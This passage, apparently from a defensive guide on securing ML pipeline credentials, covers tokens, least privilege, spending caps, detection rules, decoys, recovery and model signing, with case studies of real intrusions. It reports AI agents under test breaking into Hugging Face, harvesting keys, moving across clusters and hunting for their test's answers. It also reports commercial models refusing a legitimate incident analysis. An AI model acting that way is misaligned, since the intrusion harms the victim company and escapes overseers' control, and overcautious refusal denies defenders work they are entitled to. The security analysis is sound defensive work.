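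The calculation also leaves out stolen data. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, an intruder can copy 450 gigabytes in an hour, and might copy a fraud model's file in a few seconds. Short-lived credentials therefore protect a company's money much better than they protect its models.

### Short-lived tokens for verified programs

With workload identity, a program has to prove its identity each time it needs access, instead of proving only that it has a stored key. It then gets a token that soon expires. The proof often uses OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one system accept another's signed statement about who a user or program is.

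Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes how this works for its Claude models. Suppose the fraud team runs a job that uses Claude to summarise customers' disputes. The company's own identity system gives the job a signed statement of its identity. The job sends the statement to Anthropic, which checks it against rules the company has set. If the statement satisfies those rules, Anthropic returns a short-lived token tied to one service account.

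Workload identity federation removes the permanent key that a developer might paste into code or leave in a notebook. According to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, there are then no fixed Anthropic credentials to replace or leak. Its tokens also expire, so a forgotten one stops working. According to Google Cloud, an attacker entered a company in late 2025 with Amazon keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 security incident at a password-management provider. A token from 2022 would have expired about three years before the attack.

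The main drawback is the work of setting up an identity system and writing the rules. Long training runs also have to request new tokens as the old ones expire, and if the identity system fails, the jobs that depend on it may stop.

Short-lived tokens give little protection if the intruder controls the machine that requests them, because the intruder can keep requesting new ones. Some identities also have permission to create tokens for others. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that intruders used this permission to get temporary credentials for more powerful accounts, then took passwords and keys from the cloud services where companies store secrets.

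An attacker can also steal a token after a legitimate login. The group UNC6993 set up a page that looked like a portal for sharing access to language models and persuaded visitors to paste in data containing an active token. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, didn't stop the group because the visitors had already completed any such check when they logged in.

### The OpenID Connect breach

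In 2025, Mandiant investigated a break-in at a company whose automated deployment jobs ran on GitHub and used temporary credentials to access its Amazon cloud account. Amazon issued the credentials based on GitHub's signed statements about the jobs, so the jobs didn't need a permanent Amazon key. An attacker still went from one stolen token to full control of the cloud account in less than 72 hours, according to Google Cloud.

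The break-in began with a supply-chain attack on 24 August 2025, when an unknown group added credential-stealing malware to Nx, a popular package for software developers. An Nx plugin in an employee's code editor updated itself and ran the malware, which stole the employee's GitHub token and posted it in a public repository.

Two days later, a group that Google calls UNC6426 searched the company's code on GitHub and found the credentials of a service account. On the third day, it used that account to obtain temporary Amazon credentials through the trusted connection. These belonged to a deployment role that was allowed to create other roles, so the group created one with full administrator rights, which would remain after the temporary credentials expired.

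The group copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's private repositories public. The company noticed the attack three days after the first compromise and quickly removed the intruders.

| What the attackers did | What Google Cloud recommends |
|---|---|
| Stole a token through a package update | Blocking or isolating code that packages run during installation |
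| Used the token across the company's GitHub | Tokens that expire soon and open only named repositories |
| Obtained credentials for the deployment role | A role that can update existing systems but not create new ones |
| Created an administrator role | A second approval, or permission that lasts only for the task |
| Copied files and shut down servers | A network and identity boundary around important data and services |

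The connection between GitHub and Amazon worked as the company had set it up, but the company had given too much power to any job that could use it. Replacing a stored key with short-lived tokens moves the risk to the rules for issuing them and the permissions they carry. A company therefore has to protect the accounts that can change those rules, or change the jobs that can get tokens, as carefully as an administrator's password.

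Google Cloud, which sells such a boundary, writes that one would have blocked the copying and destruction even though the attackers had stolen credentials. That may be too confident, because the victim's deployment jobs would have needed a way through the boundary, and the attackers had already misused the connection those jobs relied on. The narrower role is a more convincing fix, because it would have removed the permission the attackers needed to become administrators.

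### Separate identities and least privilege

Least privilege means giving each identity only the permissions its task needs. The fraud team can't do this if its notebooks, training jobs and deployment system share one service account, because that account must have every permission that any of them needs.

| Identity | What it needs | What it shouldn't be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Reading a sample of the data, writing test results | Reading all card records, changing production |
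| Training job | Reading one project's data, submitting a candidate model | Approving its own model |
| Deployment system | Reading approved models, updating the live service | Reading training data, creating accounts |
| Live service | Reading current features and the approved model | Changing either of them |

In a reach graph, giving each system its own identity removes the arrows from the notebook's credential to production. This separation fails if one system still stores another's key.

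A company can also set permissions by project or by artifact. Limiting the fraud team's account to its own project protects the marketing team's models if that account's credential is stolen. Within the project, a training job might have permission to read the past two years of purchase records and write only to its own output folder. An intruder with that job's credential could still steal those records, but couldn't overwrite the model in production.

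Limiting what a stolen credential can do is harder on ML platforms because an administrator has to restrict access to both a model's registry entry and its files. On SageMaker, Hawkins replaced a model's files using only storage access. Hawkins also recommends deleting old model files that nobody needs, which prevents their misuse more reliably than any permission.

Limiting permissions is mostly administrative work. Someone has to decide who needs which permissions, and people tend to accumulate them as they change projects. Google Cloud offers a tool that finds excessive permissions and suggests removing them. Such suggestions need checking, since a job that runs once a year may need a permission that looks unnecessary.

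*SecMLOps* divides responsibility for security among eight roles, from business managers to engineers who specialise in securing ML systems. A fraud team of four is too small to assign each role to a different person, but it can still give its programs separate identities. It can also follow Hawkins's suggestion to give each employee a separate account for ML administration, so that a stolen password for an everyday account doesn't give access to the training systems.

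### Restriction to known networks

A company can make its storage and models accept a credential only from approved networks or addresses, so a thief who copies a key can't use it from anywhere else. Unit 42 recommends this against services that resell access to language models, because those services send requests from their own machines. Hawkins recommends it for notebooks and the storage that holds model files.

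The restriction is easiest for programs that always run in the same place, such as the live fraud service. It is harder for employees who travel and for rented build machines whose addresses change. If the company approves a cloud provider's whole address range to keep its builds working, it may also let in that provider's other customers.

An intruder who is already inside an approved network can still use the credential. For example, malware on the fraud team's training machines would send its requests from an approved address.

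### A separate key for each vendor

Outside companies need credentials too, and the customer often doesn't know how well those companies protect them. In Mandiant's cases from late 2025, 21% of intrusions began with a compromised third party. In one campaign, attackers stole access tokens for Drift, an application from the sales-software company Salesloft. Google Cloud reports that they used the tokens to copy large amounts of customer data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. Google recommends checking what each outside application can reach and removing any access it doesn't need.

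Suppose the fraud team sends data to one vendor for labelling and to another for model training. If both vendors use the same key, revoking it after a breach at one stops work at both, and the logs may not show which vendor leaked it. With separate keys, the team can cut off one vendor and keep working with the other. The team can also limit each key to a folder containing only that vendor's data and set it to expire when the contract ends.

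More keys take more work to issue and replace, although workload identity can avoid that work with vendors that support it. A key limited to one folder also protects only the data outside that folder, and the folder Cursor shared with Fireworks contained other credentials. The company has to limit the data it shares as well as the permission to read it.

### Spending limits

A spending limit stops a service when charges reach a set amount. It works even if nobody has noticed the theft or identified the key responsible. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced such a limit for Google's Gemini models in March. Customers can set a different limit for each project.

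Google's project limit is monthly, so it gives weaker protection than the daily limit in the earlier calculation. A company that normally spends $2,000 a day would need a monthly limit of about $60,000. A thief spending $100,000 a day would use that up in a little over 14 hours, and one spending $125,000 an hour would do so in 29 minutes.

Enforcement also takes time. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports a delay of about ten minutes. At the slower rate, a thief could spend almost $700 in that time, and at the faster rate about $21,000. Google Cloud warns that customers must pay for any usage during the delay, and suggests setting the limit slightly below the most they can afford.

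Google also caps Gemini charges. The cap is $250 for a new paying customer, and between $20,000 and more than $100,000 for a customer that has paid $1,000 in total and made its first payment at least 30 days ago. The higher cap may be far above what the customer normally spends, so it is a poor substitute for a limit the customer sets itself.

A limit on the number of requests can take effect sooner, because the provider can count requests as they arrive. In the theft of nearly $1 million, each request cost about $2. If the victim had allowed one request a second, the thief could have made at most 28,800 requests in eight hours, costing about $58,000. Sugue reports that Google and Mandiant recommend quotas for each model and keys that work only with particular models. A key limited to a cheap model is much less valuable to a reseller.

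Limits can also interrupt legitimate work. IT Brief UK reports that a block stays until someone lifts it, and that customers still pay for computing they booked in advance. A thief who uses up the limit could therefore shut down the company's own service. If experiments and production are in separate projects, each with its own limit, a key stolen from an experiment's notebook won't stop the live service.

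According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the service restarts automatically in the next budget period, usually on the first of the month. If the company hasn't revoked the stolen key by then, the thief can resume using it. An intruder with a privileged account may not have to wait. Unit 42 describes attackers who use privileged developer accounts to remove spending limits and turn off alerts. The people and programs that use models shouldn't be able to change the spending limits.

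Each provider's spending limit covers only its own service, as the software company Torii points out. A company that uses four providers needs four limits, and has to check that they are still in place. Torii writes that OpenAI removed firm limits on API spending earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July. Unit 42 says victims have very little recourse for recovering the money.

### A second person's approval

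Many companies test a model automatically and then have a person review it before it enters production, a process that *Towards Secure MLOps* calls a gated approval workflow. For security, the system has to require that the reviewer be someone other than the person who submitted the model. An intruder with one data scientist's account could then submit an altered fraud-detection model but couldn't put it into production.

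Approval causes delay, and if thieves find a new way to steal from cardholders on a Saturday night, the fraud team may not want to wait until Monday for a reviewer. The company can keep a second reviewer on call or allow an emergency release that alerts the whole team. Google Cloud recommends the same kind of approval for deleting backups, clearing logs and shutting down servers. Those actions happen less often, so the delay matters less.

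A reviewer may unknowingly approve a harmful model. A model with a backdoor, for example, can score well on every ordinary test. Review is better at stopping an unexpected release, because the reviewer can check with the colleague who supposedly submitted it.

Approval also fails if files can reach production without it, as with the direct upload the LiteLLM attackers used. In the fraud pipeline, an intruder could wait for approval and then replace the file in storage. The live service therefore has to check that the file it loads is the one the reviewer approved.

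### Advice for three cloud platforms

IBM's researchers and the journalists who reported on their tests give advice for Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's ML platforms. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Research Highlights Vulnerabilities in MLOps Platforms* summarises the advice for Microsoft's and Google's platforms. For Amazon's SageMaker, the table uses Hawkins's advice for ML training systems in general.

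| Platform | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning | Multi-factor authentication, isolated networks, encryption, permissions based on each person's role |
| Vertex AI | Least privilege, few permissions for service accounts, no external internet addresses, detailed logs |
| SageMaker | Expiring access tokens, restricted access to model storage, automatic shutdown of idle machines, checks for altered models |

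Encryption does little against a stolen credential, because the platform decrypts the data for any account with permission to read it. Multi-factor authentication protects passwords better than tokens, because a user can complete every login check correctly and still have a token stolen, as may have happened to the data scientist deceived in IBM's Azure example. Restrictions on roles and storage still apply after a credential is stolen, so they deserve priority.

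Hawkins also recommends limiting how long code can run in a notebook and giving it as few permissions as possible. The time limit makes it harder for an intruder to keep a connection open through the notebook. It would also stop legitimate overnight experiments, so the team would have to move long experiments to the training cluster.

### RAND's levels and official requirements

The most influential scale for protecting AI models comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the American research institute RAND. The report defines five security levels for a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Each level describes the strongest attacker that the protection would probably stop.

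| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

RAND's advice includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. On RAND's scale, someone who tries keys from public code is roughly a level 2 attacker, while TeamPCP's campaigns look more like level 3. The scale concerns stolen weights, so a company could reach level 4 and still lose $1 million to someone who used its API key without access to the model file.

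AI companies have since built on this approach. Google DeepMind's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's scale to recommend about level 2 security for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, and about level 4 for those that could fully automate AI research. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter security for the release of Claude Opus 4, mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for states. The company required two people to authorise access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that stored the weights.

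Governments have mostly set goals and left the choice of controls to companies. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to state which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering.

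These rules don't cover the payments company's fraud model, which is neither general-purpose nor at the frontier. The British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is more relevant because it applies to all kinds of AI systems. It asks developers to control access to their models, data and training pipelines, and to keep development environments separate, with least-privilege access.

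### Whether tight permissions slow research

Data scientists lose time and may try fewer ideas if they have to wait for permission each time an experiment needs new data. If 20 data scientists each make two requests a month and wait four working hours for each, the team loses up to 160 hours a month, about as much as one full-time employee works. The loss would be smaller if they had other work to do while they waited.

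The evidence on how much least privilege slows researchers down is indirect. *SecMLOps* measured how security measures affected the performance of a pedestrian-detection system, which tells us little about how fast researchers work. *Towards Secure MLOps* reports that security often gets too little attention because of pressure to release models quickly. That shows that companies care about speed, but not that least privilege would slow them down much.

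There is better evidence that people work around inconvenient rules. In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Adams and Sasse found that employees who had to remember many changing passwords wrote them down or chose weak ones. The coding agents that published private screenshots did something similar. A data scientist who can't get access to the feature store might borrow a colleague's token or copy the data to a laptop, where none of the company's limits apply.

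This argument is much stronger against slow approvals than against narrow permissions. The fraud team could let its data scientists use artificial or anonymised records freely, and automatically grant them a day's access to real card records when they state a reason. It could require human approval only for changes to production, which are much rarer than experiments. Workload identity may save researchers time once it is running, because they no longer have to request, store and replace keys for their jobs.

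## Detecting misuse and restoring trust in the pipeline

Limits on a credential reduce what a thief can do with it, but they don't reveal the theft. Someone using a data scientist's stolen token makes the same kinds of request as the data scientist, and the systems grant them because the account has permission. MITRE notes in its catalogue that legitimate credentials can make intruders harder to detect, and Uber got no alert in October for the same reason.

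Evidence of misuse is usually in the pattern of requests. A data scientist on the fraud team might look up one model's record on any working day, but looking up every model in the company within ten minutes is odd, even if the account has permission to read them all.

### Signals and the logs they need

| Signal | Log the company needs | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Listing far more models, runs or tables than usual | Requests to the registry, tracker or feature store, with the account's name | A new employee looking around |
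| Downloading many files from a registry | Reads of individual files in storage | A move to a new platform |
| Requests from a new location | The network address of every request, not only of logins | Travel, or a new cloud region |
| Activity at odd times | Timestamps, and several weeks of history for each account | A deadline |
| A burst of refused requests | Refusals as well as successes | A broken script |

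These signals work better for programs than for people. The live fraud service reads one model after each release, always from the same machines, so even a single request from its account to list every model is worth investigating. Data scientists explore as part of their job, and their normal activity changes with each project. Separate identities also help with detection, because almost any activity could be normal for an account shared by notebooks, training jobs and the deployment system.

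The logs needed to detect misuse may not exist. Amazon's audit log records administrative actions by default, but it records reads of individual stored files only if the customer turns that on and pays for it. A company could therefore know who looked at the fraud model's registry entry but not who downloaded the model. Azure customers also have to turn on detailed storage logs.

A company also has to keep its logs long enough. CrowdSec took 117 days to learn that its code had been copied. If the only record had been in a log that kept 30 days of history, it would have disappeared almost three months before anyone knew to look for it.

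### IBM's detection rules

Hawkins published rules for detecting the attacks IBM's team had carried out on Azure Machine Learning and SageMaker. Each rule matches a combination of several ordinary events.

| Rule | Events that trigger it together |
|---|---|
| SageMaker model theft | Listing models, reading a model's details, checking the storage's version settings, downloading a file |
| SageMaker model poisoning | The same four events and an upload |
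| SageMaker notebook misuse | Listing notebooks, then stopping one, changing its start-up settings and restarting it |
| Azure model poisoning | Reading the records of models and their storage, and both downloading and uploading files |

The SageMaker rules require all the events to come from the same account and network address within 24 hours. The Azure rule matches events by subscription and resource group, Azure's units for organising a customer's systems, so in a busy team one person's download and another's upload might together trigger an alert. Hawkins's conference slides list further Azure rules for detecting the surveying and theft of models and the surveying, theft and poisoning of datasets.

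Hawkins gives search terms for MLflow's server logs, but an administrator first has to configure the server to record enough detail. One of the terms is the name of IBM's own attack tool. Searching for it would catch a careless intruder using that tool, but not one who had renamed it or written another.

The rules found the attacks in IBM's demonstrations, but Hawkins doesn't report how often they raise false alarms in a working company. The poisoning rule would flag a data scientist who browses the registry, downloads a model, improves it and uploads the result, but it would miss an intruder who spreads the same steps over a week.

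Leaked documents also weaken these rules. The theft rule depends partly on the intruder having to search for a model. Someone who has the model's storage address from a leaked design note could download the file without listing the stored files first, leaving a single event that looks like routine work. The company would then need another signal, such as access from a new location.

### A thousand false alarms

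Suppose the payments company's ML systems record 100,000 sessions in a month, and one belongs to an intruder. A rule is certain to flag the intruder but also flags 1% of legitimate sessions. The number of false alerts is

99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000.

Only one alert in about 1,001 is real. Checking them all at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, or about a month of one person's working time. By the 500th false alarm, that person may well be checking less carefully.

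*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) explains that because intrusions are so rare, a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how seldom it flags innocent activity. A rule that caught only half of intruders but flagged one legitimate session in 100,000 would be far easier to work with than the rule in the example.

Requiring two signals before raising an alert reduces false alarms. Suppose bulk downloads and new locations each occur in 1% of 100,000 legitimate sessions a month. If they are independent, both occur in 0.01% of sessions, which leaves ten false alerts. But the two signals often have the same cause, such as a data scientist copying a project to a new laptop while travelling. If a fifth of the sessions with one signal also have the other, 200 false alerts remain. Requiring both signals also means missing more intrusions. If each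 appears in 80% of intrusions, also independently, both appear in only 64%.

The company can also apply its strictest rules only where misuse would do the most harm. If 500 of the 100,000 sessions can change production, a 1% false-alarm rate on those sessions produces five false alerts. Those rules would miss an intruder who only copies data, so the company would still need other rules for its most valuable files.

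### Canary credentials and decoy documents

A canary credential is a decoy with no legitimate use. It grants no access, but any attempt to use it sends an alert. The fraud team could leave one in a notebook or storage bucket, labelled as a key to the feature store. A decoy document works similarly. Nobody needs to open a file called "feature store passwords" in an abandoned project folder, so the company can treat any access to it as suspicious. A fake model in the registry would help catch someone who downloads everything.

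Decoys avoid most false alarms because legitimate users have no reason to touch them. Curious employees can still trigger them, as can the company's own security scanners, which may open every file. The security team has to keep a list of its decoys, and anyone who can read that list can avoid them.

Automated attacks make canary credentials more effective. Suppose a bucket contains 20 keys, five of them decoys. An intruder who tries three at random has a 60% chance of using a decoy. A program that tests all 20 is certain to use one, unless it can recognise decoys in advance. It can sometimes do so when the decoys come from a well-known service and share features.

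In Dragos's study of prompt theft, the best recent measurement, thieves tried some of the planted decoy keys within hours. A decoy can therefore give a quick warning, but only if the thief takes and tries it.

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter et al., 2021) describes a controlled experiment with decoy computers, in which more than 130 professional security testers attacked a test network over two days. Decoys affected the attackers most when the researchers had told them that the network might contain some. A company may therefore gain from disclosing that it uses decoys, as long as it keeps their locations secret. Neither study shows what share of real intruders a company's own canary credentials would catch.

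### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets uploaded by its users, published an unusually full account of an intrusion into its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

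The intruder, an AI system acting without human direction, got in by uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. The company's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, and flaws in that process let the intruder read files and run code on a server. The intruder then collected credentials for the company's cloud account and clusters, and moved between several clusters over a weekend.

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) traces the spread to a few credentials. On Saturday 11 July, the intruder read a stored object containing 136 keys. It used one key to register devices on Hugging Face's private network 181 times. Another, which the company had shared across clusters, gave it administrator rights on two clusters within a second. In a reach graph, that object would have had 136 outgoing arrows.

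### Alerts that nobody saw in time

The intrusion produced many warning signs. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that Hugging Face's defences blocked repeated attempts over several days to make its servers send forbidden requests, but nobody followed them up. The intruder also used an internal machine's credentials from outside the company. None of the 181 device registrations with the same key raised an alert.

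Elastic, which sells detection software, writes that its existing rules already cover the kinds of behaviour involved. Even if they do, an alert is useful only if someone acts on it. Hugging Face's own system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, connected the signals and recognised an attack. But Delinea, citing the later timeline, reports that the system did not rate the alert as serious enough to call the on-call team.

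The first disclosure presented the automated system as a success and mentioned the failure only indirectly. Hugging Face listed among its improvements that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Both accounts are accurate, since the system did flag the compromise, but a company that read only the first might buy a similar system without checking whom it alerts on a Saturday night.

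Event counts were also a poor guide to importance. Only 271 of the roughly 17,600 actions, about 1.5%, belonged to the three phases in which the intruder moved through internal systems, and most of the rest failed. A rule that counts failed requests could have given an early warning, but it wouldn't have flagged the one successful read that exposed 136 keys.

Before staff responded to the alert, permissions limited the damage. The company's systems refused 84 operations on its credential store and cluster keys, and the intruder could not reach the main production database. Delinea, which sells access-control products, has a commercial interest in this point, but Hugging Face's own timeline records the refusals. The intruder succeeded where the company had granted broad permissions, such as those of the shared cluster credential.

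### Reading 17,000 events

Hugging Face used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what had happened. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

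Much of this log came from an outside machine that the intruder had used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved the machine's records while stopping the attack, then matched them with its own logs. Most victims won't get such a detailed record, so they would have to rely on their own logs.

The first automated scan of the captured traffic found very few stolen secrets because the intruder had encoded them. After the team worked out the encoding, it found about four times as many. A company that replaced only the credentials found in the first scan would have left most of the stolen ones working.

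Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials throughout its infrastructure, even on clusters the intruder had never entered. It also wiped and rebuilt one core cluster as a precaution. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, says the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. The intruder had left test code that responders couldn't tell apart from rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), so rebuilding was safer than deciding which pieces were harmless.

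The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, credits the recovery to replacing credentials on a large scale, rebuilding machines from clean copies and reconstructing events with AI. Hugging Face's team reviewed the post-mortem, so it isn't fully independent. The measures are sensible, but one case can't show which mattered most.

When Hugging Face first reported the intrusion, it didn't know who was behind it or which AI model was involved. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities. Hugging Face had already stopped the activity by the time the two companies spoke.

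Hugging Face could start recovering without knowing who the intruder was, but knowing helped explain what the intruder wanted. In its first disclosure, the company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data. It later concluded that the intruding models had been looking for the solutions to their test, and that the only customer content they had opened was five datasets apparently connected with that test. The models had also read some technical records of searches.

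### The order of recovery

A company that discovers misuse should first copy its logs and disks to storage that the compromised accounts can't change. Rebuilding a training machine erases whatever the intruder left on it, and some clusters delete a job's records soon after the job ends. If the intruder is still copying files, the company can't spend a day preserving evidence, so it helps to routinely send logs to separate storage.

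The next step is to cut the intruder's access, preferably everywhere at once. If the fraud team disables a stolen notebook token but leaves the deployment key working, the intruder learns that someone has noticed and may use the key while it still works. Disabling an account may not cancel temporary tokens it has already obtained, so the team may have to block those separately. Some of the tokens created during the Hugging Face intrusion were valid for 24 hours.

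The company can then replace credentials, starting with those that can issue others. At Hugging Face, the intruder had obtained a private key that the company used to sign identity tokens, and could use it to create new tokens that the systems accepted as genuine. If a team replaced 100 ordinary keys first, at ten minutes each, and left such a signing key until last, the intruder could keep creating valid tokens for almost 17 hours.

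After securing the signing keys and administrator accounts, the team should secure the places that store credentials, such as a secrets vault or the bucket in the fraud pipeline. If the intruder can still read the bucket, the new deployment key is no safer than the old one. The team can then replace ordinary keys, using the reach graph to help decide the order. It should also test that each old key has stopped working, since some keys stolen through LiteLLM still worked months later.

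Replacing only the credentials an intruder used takes less work than replacing all of them, and it is reasonable if each credential has one user and a complete log. But several Hugging Face clusters shared a credential, and Delinea argues that shared credentials make it hard to tell who used them and where. A company has to replace more credentials when it can't determine from its logs which ones the intruder used.

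The last step is to check the code, data and models. MITRE notes that intruders may leave poisoned data or altered models to keep their foothold after credentials change. It makes sense to start with the code and container images, because the team needs trustworthy programs to check everything else.

Trust in the data is harder to restore. If the intruder could write to the fraud team's records for 14 days, and 50,000 new records arrive each night, 700,000 new records are suspect. Older records may also have changed. If the team kept a fingerprint of each night's data, it could find the altered older records quickly, but it would have no trusted fingerprints to compare the new ones with. The team might check the new records' labels against the original disputes or leave those two weeks out of the training data.

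Any model trained during those 14 days, or whose file the intruder could have replaced, is also suspect. The team can go back to a version from before the intrusion and check more purchases by hand while it trains a new model.

Hugging Face's first disclosure gave two kinds of assurance. The company said it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, and had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The value of finding no evidence depends on how much the company could see, while verifying files requires a trustworthy record of what they should contain.

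### Model signing

A cryptographic signature can provide that record. A program first computes the model file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. The signer then signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and compare the signed hash with the hash of their own copy.

In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, published a common format for signing models. It released version 1.0 of its signing software in April and a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing, in June. A model often consists of many files, so the publisher lists the hash of each one and signs the whole list. The signature is a separate file, so companies can add it without changing the model or its format. The chipmaker Nvidia has used this method to sign the models it publishes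 in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

The signer can use an ordinary key, a certificate or Sigstore, a free service that uses temporary keys tied to a login, so an intruder has no permanent signing key to steal. But Sigstore's public log can show who signed something and when, including an email address or the name of an internal build job. A company may therefore prefer a private log or its own keys for an unannounced model.

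Signing model files would stop the replacement attack that Hawkins demonstrated on SageMaker, but only if the live service checks the signature every time it loads a model. An intruder with write access to storage could replace the fraud model's file but couldn't produce a valid signature for the new one. The service would refuse to load it, and the refusal would be a strong sign of tampering.

The protection also depends on who can sign models. If the signing key is in the same environment as the training job, an intruder who takes over the job can sign a malicious model. LiteLLM's build system had a similar weakness. The fraud team could keep the key in a separate service that signs a model only after a second person approves it.

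The signatures on old models remain valid, so the live service also needs a signed record of which version is currently approved.

### Provenance records

A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not that the training data was clean. If an intruder had already marked hundreds of fraudulent purchases as undisputed, the fraud team would train, test, approve and sign a model using those false labels, and every later signature check would pass.

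A provenance record covers some of the model's earlier history by listing the code, dataset versions, settings and machines that produced it, usually with a hash for each file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, defines such records for software, and companies can apply the same idea to models. The system that runs the training job should write and sign the record, because an intruder who controlled the job could forge any record the job wrote itself.

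These records make recovery much faster. Suppose the fraud team has 40 model versions and learns that someone altered its data on 3 May. If the records show that only three versions used data from after that date, the team can focus on those. Without the records, it would have to work out which data each version had used from file dates and colleagues' memories.

A provenance record can accurately describe poisoned data. If the false labels were already present when the training system hashed the dataset, later checks of the unchanged data will still match. The team then has to examine the data itself, for example by comparing a sample of labels with the cardholders' original disputes.
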